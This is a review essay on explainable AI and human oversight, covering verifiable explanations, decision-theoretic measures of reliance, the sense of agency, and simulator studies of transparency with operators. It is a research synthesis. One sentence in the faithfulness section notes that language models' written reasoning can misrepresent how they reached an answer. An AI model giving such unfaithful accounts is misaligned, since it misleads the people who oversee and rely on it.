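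In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reanalysed data from an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. Heat maps highlighting the words that influenced the model raised participants' accuracy by 10 percentage points. Maps highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlap. Because random highlights carry no evidence about whether a prediction is right, most of the gain probably came from participants accepting more predictions from a model that was much better at the task than they were.

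### Explanations that let the operator check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's recommendation. The goal is complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone. In the paper's central example, an AI system reports that a maze has a route to the exit. Without an explanation, the user must either believe it or solve the maze. If the system also draws the route, the user can trace it in seconds and reject it if it runs through a wall. Many hard computational problems are also much faster to check than to solve.

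Most explanations in the literature don't let the user check the answer. A film-review classifier might call a review positive and highlight its praise for the special effects. The highlights can accurately show what drove the classifier even though the reviewer concludes, a few lines later, that the film was terrible. Fok and Weld call such cases "plausible but wrong". An answer can also be right when the stated reason is bad. A user who spots the bad reason may then reject the right answer, and even a user who doesn't reject it still has to solve the problem from scratch.

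Fok and Weld tabulate 29 tests of explanations. Of the 24 tests whose explanations did not allow verification, 21 produced no complementary performance, and in the other three people achieved it with recommendations and confidence scores alone. All five tests with checkable explanations produced it. However, Fok and Weld sorted the explanations after the results were public, and the tasks differ in more than their explanations. Answers to trivia questions are easier to confirm than predictions about whether a defendant will reoffend, which depend on future events.

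Some explanations also allow more verification than others. A drawn route proves that a way out exists, but a faulty drawing doesn't prove that there is none. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to the recommended exit hardly helps, because the user must also know the routes to the other two. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest route to each exit would work. Similarly, a display that plots both aircraft's projected tracks, with the closest distance for a right turn and for a left turn, would help the operator with crossing traffic more than one that lists closing speed as the most heavily weighted factor. The operator can compare the tracks with the radar and see the storm that the system has missed. In question answering, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) similarly reports that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching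 by 12 per cent.

An explanation is a good reason for more confidence when it is more likely to accompany a right answer than a wrong one. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely. If an AI says there is a route through a maze and shows it, an operator who checks the route and finds it valid can be almost certain the AI is right, because no valid route could be shown if none existed. Highlights that look as sensible for wrong answers as for right ones have a likelihood ratio near 1, so they should barely change the operator's confidence.

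### Measuring reliance and the value of an explanation

Judging reliance by outcomes can be unfair to the decision-maker. Fok and Weld describe two identical loan applications that receive the same AI advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so under the usual definition the lender was right to follow the advice the first time and wrong the second, even though the lender could not have told the cases apart. They propose judging the strategy instead, so that reliance is appropriate when people follow the AI's judgment or their own, whichever is more likely to be right given the available information.

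People can also score highly on appropriate reliance and still make poor decisions. Fok and Weld imagine two people who sort images into 1,000 classes with an AI system that is right 10 per cent of the time. Both always know whether the AI is right, and they decide for themselves when it is wrong. Their reliance is equally good, but the person who is 80 per cent accurate alone reaches 82 per cent with the AI, while the person who is 50 per cent accurate alone reaches only 55 per cent. With so many classes, knowing that the AI's answer is wrong does little to help them find the right one.

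In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's judgement and the system's advice, then follows either the judgement or the advice, whichever is more likely to lead to a good outcome. They measure reliance only in cases where the person and the system disagree. A person can fall short of the ideal by following the system too often or too rarely (reliance loss), or by following it in the wrong cases (discrimination loss).

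In a hypothetical set of 100 conflicts, the operator and the system disagree about which of two manoeuvres to choose. The weather is clear in 60 of them, and the system is right in 50 of those. The other 40 involve storms, and the system is right in only 10. Always following the system yields 60 correct decisions. An ideal chooser follows the system in clear weather and the operator in storms, and gets 50 + 30 = 80. An operator who follows the system in 70 cases, regardless of the weather, can expect 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54. An ideal chooser who also had to follow the system 70 times would do so in all 60 clear cases and 10 of the stormy ones, and could expect 75. The operator can therefore expect 26 fewer correct decisions than the unconstrained ideal chooser, 5 from following the system too often and 21 from following it in the wrong cases.

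Guo, Wu and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they reanalysed an experiment with law-school admission questions. Participants followed the AI system too often, as the original researchers had suspected, but most of their loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. An explanation that only made them more cautious would therefore have recovered very little of that loss.

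A related set of measures concerns the explanation itself. Guo, Ustun and Hullman define its value by the improvement in decisions that it makes possible, and compare three quantities:

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Theoretic value | The best possible decisions with all the information about each case, against the best with none |
| Human-complementary value | The best possible decisions with all that information, against the best that an ideal reasoner could make from people's unexplained decisions alone |
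| Behavioural value | People's actual decisions with the explanation, against their decisions without it |

They also prove that an ideal reasoner who already has the case's features and the model's prediction gains nothing from an explanation, because the explanation is computed from them. Any benefit must therefore come from people's failure to extract everything from the information they have. This is compatible with the odds calculation if the likelihood ratio accounts for what the operator has already absorbed. An operator with only a minute has not worked through every speed and angle, so an explanation that draws attention to the decisive one can still be evidence.

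The measures can show in advance that an explanation is unlikely to help. In an experiment on judging whether product reviews were positive, explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Guo, Ustun and Hullman calculate that the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what participants' own decisions reflected. In the earlier *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) adapted SHAP to highlight the information that people tend to miss. Adding this version to a standard SHAP explanation reduced errors more than the standard explanation alone.

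Guo, Ustun and Hullman reject verifiability as a general requirement. An operator can't verify the turn on the screen from a notice that the model is unreliable in storms, but the notice can prompt them to use what they know about the weather. This view seems right, and it implies that verification is one especially strong way for an explanation to be informative. Fok and Weld leave some room for other ways, since they accept that an explanation sometimes helps by revealing an egregious error.

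All these measures assume that someone can tell which decision was right. Benk and Sokol object that many real decisions lack settled goals and a known list of options, and that experiments often force such problems into a form with one correct answer. Their example is a hiker whose AI tool correctly recommends the shorter path, which turns out to have no shelter from the storm. Keeping two aircraft five miles apart is a well-defined goal, so calibration works there. The choice between accepting a long detour, holding, and asking a more experienced colleague is less clearly defined, and an operator may need help with it before anyone can sensibly score their trust in the recommended turn.

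### Why unfaithful explanations weaken the case

An operator who checks an explanation for signs of bad reasoning needs it to be faithful to the process that produced the output. If the adviser has learned to rely on the airline's call sign, a faithful feature attribution can reveal the fault, but an unfaithful one may list closing speed and crossing angle instead.

Cases in which an explanation misrepresents how a model reached its output are well documented. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which some methods for highlighting the important parts of an image gave similar pictures even after researchers had randomised the model's parameters. It also recounts an example from computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a method highlighted almost the same parts of a dog photograph to explain the labels "husky" and "flute". Explanations added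 to a model tend to be least accurate near the boundary between two outputs, where an operator most needs help. The reasoning that language models write out can also misrepresent how they reached an answer.

Fok and Weld nevertheless consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision. In the maze example, if the drawn route is valid, it doesn't matter whether the system found it that way. Faithfulness is essential when the operator can't check the answer and has to infer its quality from the reasoning, or wants to learn how the system will behave next time. Even then, it isn't sufficient, because a model can follow a sensible-looking process to the wrong answer, as the film-review classifier did.

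### The dispute over whether explanations can calibrate trust

Afroogh and colleagues list "Explanations Can Calibrate User Trust" among five false assumptions of explainable AI. They cite experiments in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, without judging its content. They also cite evidence that when the model was wrong, people performed best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. They want qualified experts to test and certify a system's performance, even if no one fully understands how it works, much as doctors safely prescribed acetaminophen (paracetamol) for decades without that understanding. They also want safeguards that make users ask why a recommendation might be wrong.

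Certification would give operators a well-founded starting figure for the AI's accuracy, such as the 80 per cent in the calculations above, but it would not show which fifth of the advice is wrong. For that they need information about the particular case, and an explanation is one possible source. The five tests with checkable explanations are evidence that explanations can provide this information. Afroogh and colleagues might call a drawn route verification rather than explanation, in which case part of the disagreement is about what the word "explanation" means. Their criticism is strongest against explanations that describe how a model works but give the user no way to check the result.

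They also argue that a complete and faithful explanation of an opaque model would make the model readable and the explanation unnecessary, while an incomplete one would itself need explaining, and so on without end. The second half of this argument is unconvincing because an operator can use an incomplete explanation without being told how it relates to the model, provided somebody has measured how often it appears with right and with wrong advice. Similarly, a driver can use a fuel gauge without knowing how it works if somebody has checked its readings against the fuel in the tank.

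Rudin, by contrast, concludes from the problem of faithfulness that high-stakes decisions should use models people can read, rather than explanations of opaque ones. Afroogh and colleagues exempt readable models from their criticism. Reading the model removes the risk of a misleading account, but the operator still has to notice when the computation is wrong. For example, a short decision tree might recommend a right turn because the closing speed exceeds 400 knots. The operator can read that rule and check the speed, but still not know whether 400 knots is the right threshold for two aircraft near a storm. Fok and Weld report that studies comparing readable models to added explanations found no significant difference in people's decisions.

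## Experiments on explanations and the sense of control

An operator may have good reason to be confident in a system and still feel little control over what it does. The agency theory predicts that explanations will change this feeling and thereby make operators more likely to accept the system. Bruno Berberian of ONERA, the French aerospace lab, helped write both the theory and most of the experiments that test it directly, so there is little independent replication.

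### Measuring control through perceived time

The simplest way to find out how much control people feel is to ask them, but their answers can be misleading. Some people give the answer they think the experimenter wants, and others infer from a good result that they were in control. Many experimenters therefore also measure intentional binding, the apparent shortening of the time between a voluntary action and its effect.

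In a typical trial, the participant presses a key, hears a tone shortly afterwards and estimates the delay. The score is:

binding = estimated delay − actual delay

Someone who judges a delay of 750 milliseconds to be 600 scores −150. Researchers usually interpret a more negative score as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. People misjudge short delays for many reasons, so a single score means little, and experimenters compare average scores between conditions.

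Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021), in *Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction*, asked 180 people to reproduce the delay between an action and its outcome by pressing the space bar twice. On average, people who chose when to act made the delay 29 milliseconds too short, those who acted after a prompt from the computer made it 31 too long, and those who watched the computer act made it 84 too long. These differences are small compared with the errors' standard deviation of about 400 milliseconds. The prompt nevertheless seems to have weakened binding even though people pressed the key themselves, and more so when they were holding eight letters in memory rather than two. A message that prompts a busy operator to act could therefore reduce the feeling of control that explanations are supposed to restore.

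### Automation and success

*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which 13 people from an aerospace lab, none with particular expertise in flying, supervised a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft appeared on its path, they had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and engage it with a button. At the lowest level of automation, participants did all three. At the second level the computer chose the heading, and at the third it also set it, leaving participants only the button. At the highest level they just watched. Participants estimated the delay between engagement and a message about whether the conflict was resolved. After each block of nine trials, they also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

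Each step up in automation lengthened the estimated delays and lowered the ratings. At three of the four levels, the participants' final act was the same button press, yet binding weakened as the computer took over the preceding work. This supports the theory's claim that choosing an action contributes to the sense of agency before any effect appears. The change appeared at delays of 1.5 seconds or more but not at 0.75 seconds.

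The two measures correlated strongly within each participant (−0.84 on average), which Berberian and colleagues take as support for using binding to measure agency. This support is weaker than it looks because each correlation is based on four points and automation changed both measures. Even two unrelated feelings would correlate strongly if automation affected both.

In the dot game, by contrast, help from a computer increased players' sense of control. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, had 17 students play 60 rounds each, with the dot responding 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds after a key press. In the assisted rounds, the program discarded 44 per cent of commands at the 400-millisecond delay and 50 per cent at 700 milliseconds. Only one student noticed. Assistance raised ratings of control at both of these delays. At 100 milliseconds, it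 had no detectable effect on performance or on the ratings.

Wen and colleagues then split each effect into a part that passed through performance and a part that did not, which is the kind of analysis needed for the agency theory. In standardised units, assistance raised the sense of control by 0.13 through better performance and by 0.00 independently of performance. Delay lowered it by 0.11 through worse performance and by another 0.25 independently of performance. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis cannot prove that performance caused the sense of control, because they measured both as outcomes.

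*Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe, 2018) provides better evidence for that step. Players steered a dot to a target that changed unpredictably between white and blue, and the target's colour when the dot arrived decided whether the round counted as a success. Successful and failed rounds therefore felt almost identical to play. Players nevertheless reported more control after successes, so the result must have changed their judgement of how much control they had had during the round.

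Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, reconcile the flight simulator and dot game results by citing a tracking experiment, *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (2021). At low to medium levels of automation, the computer's help increased both performance and participants' sense of control. When the computer did more than about 90 per cent of the work, performance kept improving but the sense of control fell, apparently because participants could no longer credit themselves with the result.

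### Announced actions and displayed certainty

Le Goff and colleagues ran two experiments in which participants supervised an aircraft that avoided traffic automatically. Before a manoeuvre, the screen showed the word "AVOID" with an arrow, and a mark on a large circle indicated the direction the system had selected. These messages improved acceptance and performance, and Pagliari and colleagues report that the sense of control rose as well. These results fit the theory, although the better performance may have caused the increases in acceptance and sense of control.

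In *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022), Vantrepotte and colleagues had earlier tried a different explanation, the system's certainty. Participants saw a cloud of dots drifting left or right among others moving at random, and pressed an arrow key to avoid it. On some trials they chose the direction, and on others they had to follow the system's choice. One version of the system displayed its certainty about each direction on a scale from 0 to 100, and another did not. Showing the certainty strengthened participants' sense of agency, raised their confidence in the decision, improved their performance and made the system more acceptable to them.

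Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to confirming the whole promise, but two of its results complicate that conclusion. Relieving participants of the choice also strengthened their sense of agency, the opposite of what happened in the flight simulator. Participants also reported exerting less control in the task when they could see the system's certainty. Saving effort this way is welcome in a short experiment, but for a supervisor on a long shift it might be the start of the inattention that explanations are meant to prevent.

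The 2023 experiment used the same task and varied the system's accuracy. Vantrepotte and colleagues analysed data from 34 people, who worked with three systems: one less accurate than they were, one about as accurate and one more accurate. The certainty displayed matched each system's real accuracy. The table compares the effect of a more accurate system with the effect of showing its certainty.

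| Measure | Least to most reliable system | Certainty hidden to shown |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness rating | 45 to 67 | 54 to 59 |
| Satisfaction rating | 39 to 74 | 55 to 60 |
| Confidence in the decision (1 to 8) | 5.40 to 5.89 | 5.57 to 5.70 |
| Correct free choices | 78% to 83% | 79% to 82% |
| Binding, in milliseconds | −159 to −127 | no overall difference |

Showing the system's certainty raised participants' confidence very slightly. They also made more correct choices, so there is no sign here that the added confidence was misplaced. Participants were more confident in the choices of the better systems whether or not they could see the certainty. They could also judge each system by the tick or cross that appeared after every trial. The display helped most on hard trials, where people did little better than chance by themselves. When the certainty was shown, they agreed most with the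 best system, less with the middle one and least with the worst. Without it, they reliably distinguished only the best from the worst. Real operators rarely learn within seconds whether a decision was right, so they might gain more from such a display than these participants did.

Displaying certainty figures raised satisfaction only with the least reliable system. The increase was justified because the figures were accurate, and an unreliable system is more useful if it shows low certainty when its advice is close to a guess.

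The binding scores are harder to reconcile with the theory, because binding was strongest with the least reliable system, which participants found least acceptable. Vantrepotte and colleagues had predicted stronger binding there. They reason that people put more effort into a task when their helper is poor, and that binding reflects this effort. If they are right, binding is a doubtful measure of the sense of agency that is supposed to make a system acceptable. If it does measure that sense, agency and acceptability moved in opposite directions, which the theory does not predict. Without a certainty display, binding was also stronger when the system imposed the choice (−156) than when participants chose freely (−121), again the opposite of the flight-simulator result.

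Vantrepotte and colleagues deliberately left out ratings of control, which might have settled the matter. They worried that participants who had just reported feeling in control might then rate the system as acceptable to be consistent. This worry is reasonable, and it also applies to their 2022 experiment, which collected ratings of both control and acceptability.

### Trust in a cooking partner

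*Trusting Artificial Agents* (Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian, 2023) used a task that involves more cooperation than choosing between left and right, a video game in which a person and a machine share a small kitchen. Each of the 60 players controlled one cook, and a scripted agent controlled the other. In each 50-second round, they had to fetch onions and tomatoes, fill a pot, cook, and serve as many of the listed recipes as possible. Half the players could also see the agent's goals, next steps and intended movements. Everyone practised and then played 50 rounds, which took about an hour in total, before filling in a questionnaire.

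Players who saw the intentions trusted the agent more (p = 0.028), thought it contributed more to the team (p = 0.019), and pressed fewer keys (p = 0.046). There was no detectable difference in scores (p = 0.370). Here p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the display had no effect.

The result for trust is fragile on its own. The questionnaire produced four scales, and none reached the p below 0.0125 that the usual correction for four tests would require. *Communicating AI intentions to boost Human AI cooperation* (Berberian, Le Guillou and Pagliari, 2023) reports a second experiment with 68 new players, which offers some reassurance. Trust rose again, though the p-value was again only just below the conventional threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.047).

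Le Guillou and colleagues also conclude that the agent became more acceptable, but they did not measure acceptability directly. They took the agent's perceived contribution as a sign that players were handing over control, and took handing over control as a sign of acceptance. This inference is doubtful, since a player can credit a partner with half the work and still prefer to cook alone.

The agent followed the same script in both groups, so the extra trust came from the display, not from a difference in the agent's skill. That trust could still have been deserved if players without the display underrated the agent. Players can work around a partner more easily when they see its next move, and there are signs that this happened. Players with the display pressed fewer keys but performed about as many useful actions, such as picking up ingredients and serving dishes, so they may have wasted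 less movement.

Other results suggest that players who saw the agent's intentions trusted it too much. Teams tended to score lower when the agent did a larger share of the work, and the display raised players' estimates of that share more than it raised the share itself. In the second experiment, players could also pass ingredients to the agent. Those who saw its intentions did this more often (p = 0.003), and their teams scored significantly worse. Berberian and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the agent's poor play, which seems the most likely explanation, since the display encouraged players to cooperate with a weak partner.

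The subtitle of *Trusting Artificial Agents*, "Communication Trumps Performance", goes further than the experiment can support because the agent's skill never varied. When Vantrepotte and colleagues varied both reliability and explanation, reliability affected satisfaction about eight times as much as explanation did, and usefulness more than four times as much. Trust may respond differently from acceptability, but showing this would require good and bad agents, each with and without the display.

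In a third cooking experiment, 100 players rated their sense of control directly after each game. Seeing the agent's intentions made the ratings follow events more closely rather than simply raising them. Players with the display reported more control in the more successful games and less in the games where coordination went badly. They also felt more responsible for the outcome when the team needed ingredients that only the player could reach. For a supervisor, a sense of control that follows events may be more valuable than one that is generally higher, because an operator who feels control slipping when coordination breaks down has a reason to step in.

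### Goals, reasons and autonomy

The cooking game displayed every level of intention at once, so its results cannot show which level had the effect. *Aligning Minds and Machines* (2026) separates the levels in a driving simulation. Participants controlled the car themselves or with help from an AI system, which explained its immediate action, its more distant goal, both, or neither. Automation lowered ratings of control, and explanations restored part of the loss, most of all when they covered both levels. *Sense of Agency in Human – AI Interaction* (Le Bars, Houdoyer and colleagues, 2023), which used binding to measure the sense of agency, also found it strongest when an autonomous car explained both.

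These driving results are some of the first evidence that displaying distal intentions, the most abstract level, adds any benefit. But explanations lost some of their benefit in *Aligning Minds and Machines* when participants had declared an intention that the outcome did not match. A driver who wanted to turn left may understand why the car turned right and still feel that it took the decision away from them.

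Detailed reasons can even reduce the feeling that a decision is one's own. Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox*, gave 557 students, most of them studying business, a series of imaginary workplace decisions, such as whom to hire. Everyone received the same AI recommendations, half the students as a brief statement and the other half with six to eight bullet points of reasons. The students rated statements such as "I would have control over the final outcome" on a five-point scale. Perceived autonomy averaged 3.73 with the detailed reasons and 3.84 without.

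The difference is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and was statistically significant in only two of the six scenarios that Margondai and colleagues analysed. It also seems not to have affected general attitudes, since the two groups expressed similar confidence about working with AI after the session. By contrast, students who scored high on openness to experience, a personality trait linked to curiosity, reported slightly more autonomy when given the reasons. But Margondai and colleagues compared many subgroups, and a pattern like this can easily arise by chance.

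One of their suggestions is that a long list of reasons makes the analysis look finished and leaves the person only to approve it. If so, the result need not contradict the driving and aircraft studies, because the explanations served different purposes. A message that an aircraft is about to turn right helps the operator predict what will happen, whereas eight reasons for hiring one candidate are an argument for a particular choice. The students also never saw what came of their decisions, so they couldn't compare an outcome with a prediction, as the retrospective source of agency requires. Some of the reduction in their sense of control may even have been accurate, since a decision that rests on eight of the machine's reasons is less the student's own.

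### From feeling in control to accepting the system

None of these experiments changed only the sense of control and then measured whether acceptance changed as a result. Wen and colleagues used delays to lower only the sense of control, but they did not ask players how acceptable they found the program. In the 2022 dot task and the experiments by Le Goff and colleagues, better performance could account for much of the rise in both the sense of control and acceptability.

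Small samples limit even the clearer results. With 30 players in each group, the cooking-game experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.7 standard deviations. It would usually have missed an effect as small as the one Margondai and colleagues found. The unchanged scores are therefore compatible with a modest benefit or a modest loss. The significant differences in trust may well overstate the true effect, as significant results from small studies often do.

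The tasks also differ from supervision in ways that favour explanations. The scripted cook follows an explicit plan that the game can display correctly, whereas a learned network may have no such plan. The players were busy throughout each 50-second round, but operators tend to stop following what a reliable system is doing when it leaves them with little to do. Neither the cooking game nor the dot tasks included a sudden failure after a long quiet period, so they cannot show whether people who feel more in control notice such a failure sooner.

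## Simulator studies with operators of vehicles, aircraft and plants

A simulator lets researchers stage failures that would be dangerous in real work. Participants guide a convoy, run a nuclear plant or monitor a ship, often while doing other tasks, and the experimenter decides in advance when the automated system will give bad advice. Most of this research comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers in this field usually write about transparency, meaning how well an operator can see what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next.

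### Three levels of transparency

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, set out the model behind many of these experiments. They started from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. For each level, they list what a display should show about the automated system. A message to the operator with crossing traffic could cover all three:

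| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's state, goals and proposed action | Traffic conflict ahead. Proposed: turn right 20 degrees. |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | The other aircraft is faster and will cross ahead. Traffic above rules out a climb. |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how sure it is | Closest distance six miles, back on route in four minutes. 85 per cent likely to succeed. No weather data for the new heading. |

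An operator who already knows about the storm may find the last sentence most useful. The levels can also be presented separately. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator with very little time may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome.

They expected more information to mean more work for the operator, who has to read it. They also wrote that "it is not expected that trust will increase with transparency". In their view, a good display leads to appropriate reliance, even if that means less trust in an unreliable system.

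### Choosing plans for unmanned vehicles

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had participants play an operator directing several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an automated planner recommended one plan and provided a second as a fallback. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays, and the recommended plan was wrong in three of every eight. The first display showed only the plans. The second added the reasons for the recommendation, such as each vehicle's speed and capabilities. The third also showed sources of uncertainty, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

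*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) gives the rates at which participants accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. The last two columns of this table are calculated from those rates and the planner's record of being right five times out of eight.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | All decisions correct | All advice accepted |
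|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% | 64% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% | 67% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% | 63% |

Participants accepted about the same share of the advice with every display, but they got much better at choosing which advice to accept. With the fullest display they were right in 86 per cent of missions, against 62.5 per cent for someone who always took the planner's first choice. They also trusted the planner's recommendations more than with the plans alone, and neither workload nor response time rose. This is about the best result one could hope for from explainable AI, since confidence and correct decisions increased together.

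The task suited explanations unusually well, though. The planner went wrong because it lacked information that participants had received in messages, such as the commander's intentions. Anyone who could see which factors the planner had used could notice that one was missing. The displayed information was also always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, so the experiment did not test how people respond to a false explanation.

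### When more detail makes people less careful

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, found that a small addition to an explanation can undo much of its benefit. Sixty students and local residents, with an average age of 21, guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city while watching camera feeds for threats and answering questions from their commander. Over three missions of about half an hour each, an automated assistant suggested 18 route changes, of which 12 were right and 6 wrong.

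One group of 20 saw only the suggestion. A second group also saw the reason, such as dense fog in the area. A third saw the reason and how many hours earlier the report of it had arrived.

| Average per participant | Suggestion only | With reason | With reason and time of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
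| Correct decisions (of 18) | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Trust (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| Usability (8 to 56) | 46.8 | 40.8 | 45.8 |

A one-line reason cut the number of wrong suggestions that participants accepted by almost two thirds. Of all the suggestions, 12 were correct. Participants who saw the reason accepted about 12 suggestions in total, while those who did not see it accepted about 14. The increase in correct decisions overall was less certain (p = 0.053).

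Adding the time of the report brought back most of the errors. Wright and colleagues think the information was ambiguous, because participants had to work out whether a four-hour-old report of fog still mattered. They also think it began to overwhelm participants, but this looks doubtful, since neither the workload questionnaire nor the eye-tracking measures differed between the groups. Perhaps the time made the message look better supported. The trust scores fit this explanation, because participants who saw the time trusted the assistant significantly more than those who saw only the reason.

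Of the three versions, people made the fewest acceptance errors with the one they trusted least and found least usable, so a designer who relied on users' preferences would have rejected it.

In a second experiment, the map also showed possible hazards on the alternative route. The assistant's reasons then had little effect on how often participants accepted wrong suggestions, probably because they could already see much of what they needed to judge the routes. Showing the time of the report still seemed to lower performance.

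Other early experiments differ on the effect of showing uncertainty, which had helped Mercado and colleagues' participants reject bad plans. Bhaskara describes a study by Selkowitz and colleagues in which people watched a robotic squad member move through an obstacle course. Showing the robot's predicted outcomes improved their awareness and trust, but both gains faded when the display also showed uncertainty. Bhaskara notes that researchers differed in what information they put at each level, which makes the results hard to compare. The tasks also differed, because participants choosing between two plans could act on a warning that the planner was unsure, while those watching the robot had no decision to change.

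### Control rooms, cockpits and ships

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 simulator and laboratory studies published up to January 2021. Twelve used students or other lay people. Only four recruited people with relevant expertise, and two of those were driving studies whose experts were ordinary motorists. Nine of the 17 concerned military tasks, but none of these reported using military personnel.

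The best evidence from professionals comes from three experiments with licensed nuclear operators by Skraaning and Jamieson, described by van de Merwe and colleagues. In the first two, displays showed the automation's activity next to the relevant component, such as a valve or pump, and spoken messages also reported that activity. Operators found the work less demanding, responded faster when something went wrong, noticed more abnormal readings and achieved more of their goals. They rated their own situation awareness higher only in the second experiment, in which the messages explained why equipment had failed as well as identifying it.

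In the third experiment, an automated agent started up the whole plant from cold while the operators supervised. Two extra screens showed the agent's current step, its past actions and what it would do next. Awareness, workload and task success stayed the same, but operators noticed fewer abnormal readings and checked the plant's data less often. The extra screens may have drawn their eyes away from the plant, or a tidy list of completed steps may have looked like proof that all was well. Experienced professionals supervised less carefully when they had more information about the agent, so expertise does not protect people from the problem that Wright and colleagues found in students.

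The review's two civil-aviation studies resemble the case of the crossing aircraft. In one, participants acted as air traffic controllers and accepted or rejected automated advice on conflicts. In the other, airline pilots acted as ground operators and checked a planner's proposals for diverting aircraft whose destination had become unavailable. Across the review, transparency tended to help most when people responded to proposals, as in these studies, or supervised a system and could step in. Only two of the reviewed studies found that transparency increased workload, and the review does not cover trust.

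The benefits were weaker in the two driving studies, where participants monitored a self-driving car and never had to intervene. In one, the display showed what the car had detected, what it was doing and why. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that a transparent car did not improve situation awareness, but in the more recent driving simulation in *Aligning Minds and Machines*, explanations restored some of people's sense of control. If both results hold, an explanation can make passengers feel more in control without making them more aware of the road, which would leave them poorly prepared to take over driving.

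An explanation also adds little when the listener can already infer it. In one study, a robot reported that it saw an obstacle on one side and was turning the other way. Participants were no more aware of the situation when the robot added that it was turning to avoid a collision.

The measured effect of transparency on awareness can depend on the method used. Some researchers pause the simulation and ask participants factual questions about what is happening, while others ask participants to rate their own awareness. In an experiment that used both methods, transparency improved the answers but not the ratings. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the ratings may measure participants' confidence in their own awareness. If so, the participants had learned more without feeling better informed. It would be more dangerous if operators felt better informed without having learned more, and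 a study that used only ratings could not detect this.

In a later experiment, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 professional navigators to interpret the displays of an autonomous system that steers ships to avoid collisions and groundings (*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, 2024). The researchers had first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information they use, then designed the displays with five navigators. According to van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, transparency affected the navigators' awareness and task performance but not their mental workload. Van de Merwe takes this as support for showing supervisors a system's reasoning.

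### Telling operators where an AI is weak

Most of these displays explain a particular piece of advice, but an explanation can also describe what the AI is bad at. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, found that people and AI together performed better when people received such an explanation. In a dynamic control task, the situation keeps changing while the operator acts, so there is little time to study the reasons for each decision. An operator can learn about a weakness beforehand and use that knowledge when it is relevant.

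An operator who knows that an adviser is unreliable near storms can follow it in clear weather and use their own judgement near storms. In the earlier example of 100 conflicts, this raised the number of correct decisions from 60 to 80. An operator whose judgement near storms is even worse than the adviser's would make fewer correct decisions by taking over.

Knowing about a weakness should also raise operators' confidence in clear weather and lower it near storms. A single trust questionnaire at the end of a session would average the two effects and might show no change.

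Developers can find some weaknesses automatically, for example by training a small decision tree to predict when a model will make a mistake. The tree's branches describe the conditions in which it predicts mistakes in readable terms, such as "storm within 20 miles". This method only works for mistakes that are already in the data. A list of known weaknesses could do harm if operators assumed that the AI was safe in all other conditions.

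Mercado and colleagues' fullest display, which included statements of uncertainty, worked in a similar way. With these statements, participants rejected bad plans more often (81 per cent, up from 67), while their acceptance of good plans hardly changed (89 per cent, up from 87). Participants could use each statement as a hint about where their own information might matter.

### Explanation compared with reliability

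People can also come to trust a system because it is right. Maille, Amokrane-ferka and colleagues studied this in *Expérimentation de la confiance d'un utilisateur de système d'IA*, using an AI that gave no explanations. They based the task on AI systems that inspect parts in car factories, where early reports suggested that operators gradually turn away from a system that raises too many false alarms or misses too many faults. Thirty-two students checked how an AI had sorted images of the letter O and the digit 0. The AI made no mistakes for some students and got 10 to 30 per cent of the images wrong for others.

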